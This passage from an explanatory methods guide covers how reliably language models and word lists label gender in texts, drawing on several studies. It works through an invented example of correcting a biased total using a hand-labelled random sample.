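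Language models are less reliable on questions vaguer than whether a character is a man or a woman. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) compared how people, word lists and language models rated the portrayal of characters in children's stories. People agreed with one another fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.76 and 0.80 on four traits), but the models agreed with people much less (weighted kappa between 0.18 and 0.36). The word lists' scores had a correlation of 0.67 with human ratings for communion (roughly, warmth towards others), but only 0.04 for ability.

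Texts can also suggest gender without using any word on a gendered word list. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, asked 304 Americans how likely people are to use each of 316 descriptions, such as "a defined jawline", for a woman, a man or a non-binary person. For 53% of the descriptions, the ratings were significantly higher for one gender than for the others. Sixteen language models only partly reproduced this pattern, and matched people less well on associations with men. The models also declined to answer most often about non-binary people.

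### When the question is who is speaking

Labelling the speaker is hardest because the text may not contain a right answer. In *A Cracked Mirror*, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) had 1,060 American adults chat with language models instructed to seem masculine or feminine to varying degrees. The participants knew they were chatting with AI. They rated each partner from 0 (very masculine) to 6 (very feminine), and the average ratings followed the instructions but were less extreme. When the instruction was "neither masculine nor feminine", the average was 2.73, slightly on the masculine side of the midpoint.

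Topic mattered as well as style. When the instructions were masculine, partners who talked about sports seemed more masculine than those who talked about relationships. One participant rated a partner with "very feminine" instructions as slightly masculine because it knew about mixed martial arts. Another counted football as a sign of masculinity, then remembered that she had watched a game the day before. Fadaei and colleagues do not treat any of the ratings as correct. A classifier trained on such judgements would learn who seems masculine to other people, not who is a man.

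Language models also guess the gender of real writers. Kotek and colleagues found that GPT-4o turned a first-person story about mistakenly hunting in a national park into a report about a hunter who "found himself" in a confrontation. It also gave a barber's customer masculine pronouns. *DAIQ* (2025), a study of what models infer about people from their questions, found that some models linked questions about care to women. A program that has only the text should label the speaker's gender "unknown" for many first-person remarks. A reliable label has to come from outside the text, for example from the writer.

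### Checking the labels and correcting the total

A researcher can use imperfect labels if she knows how they go wrong. She first decides whether she is labelling the gender of the person discussed, the listener or the speaker, and how to handle unclear cases. Then at least two people label a random sample of the texts without seeing the program's labels. For *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026), two people labelled 160 texts this way, 20 from each of eight models, and could choose "nonbinary" or "unknown". If the people often disagree, the researcher needs to clarify her definition before she attributes errors to the program.

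Suppose a researcher has 10,400 biographies and wants to know how many are about women. For simplicity, each is about either a woman or a man. She labels a random 400 by hand, and a program labels all 10,400. The program labels 3,000 of the other 10,000, or 30%, as being about women. The table compares the program's labels with hers for the 400. All the numbers are invented.

| Type of text | Women | Women labelled as men | Men | Men labelled as women |
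|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third person | 120 | 18 (15%) | 180 | 6 (3%) |
| First person | 40 | 30 (75%) | 60 | 6 (10%) |
| All | 160 | 48 (30%) | 240 | 12 (5%) |

The program labels 340 of the 400 texts (85%) correctly, but it misses many more women than men, which the overall figure doesn't show. Most of the women it misses are in first-person texts, perhaps because it guesses "man" when a text contains no clue to gender.

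To correct the total, she counts each woman as 1 and each man as 0, and subtracts the program's average error from its result:

corrected share = program's share − average of (program's label − hand label)

The average error is (12 − 48) / 400 = −0.09, so the corrected share is 0.30 + 0.09 = 0.39, or about 3,900 women instead of 3,000. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is right on average if the sample is random. It also gives the variance, which is approximately

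p(1 − p) / n + (e − b²) / m

where p is the program's share, n the number of other texts, e the error rate in the sample, b the average error and m the size of the sample. Here that is 0.21 / 10,000 + (0.15 − 0.0081) / 400 = 0.000376. The square root is 0.019, so the 95% margin of error is about 3.8 percentage points.

She could also ignore the program and use only the hand labels, which give 40% with a margin of 4.8 points. The program's labels therefore make the estimate only modestly more precise. Replacing the program's labels with hand labels for the 400 texts and keeping the rest unchanged would hardly help, because it gives 3,160 women out of 10,400, or 30.4%. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) discusses all three approaches and warns that mixing the two kinds of label without a correction can leave bias in the result. If the program gives probabilities, she should keep them, since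 *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that using them instead of just the most likely label can make such estimates more precise.

The correction applies only to texts like those in the sample. Of her biographies, 25% are in the first person. In a collection where 60% are, with the same error rates and the same share of women, the program would underestimate the share of women by 16 points instead of 9. She would need a new sample for that collection. The correction also fixes only the total, so each missed woman still has the wrong label.

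When a program looks for texts about a small group, a simple random sample will contain few of the ones it misses. Suppose the program labels 100 of 10,000 texts as being about non-binary people and misses another 50. The researcher can read all 100 to find the false alarms, but a random 200 of the other 9,900 would contain only about one of the missed texts. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes this problem for labels from language models in general. In its example, removing the misses eliminated the bias in the result, while removing the false alarms didn't reduce it.

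She can read a larger share of the texts where misses are likely, such as those with "they" or "xe" and those that a word list and a language model label differently. Every text must still have a known chance of selection above zero, so that she can weight the results. If she reads one in ten of the suspicious texts and one in a hundred of the rest, each missed text she finds counts as 10 in the first group and 100 in the second.
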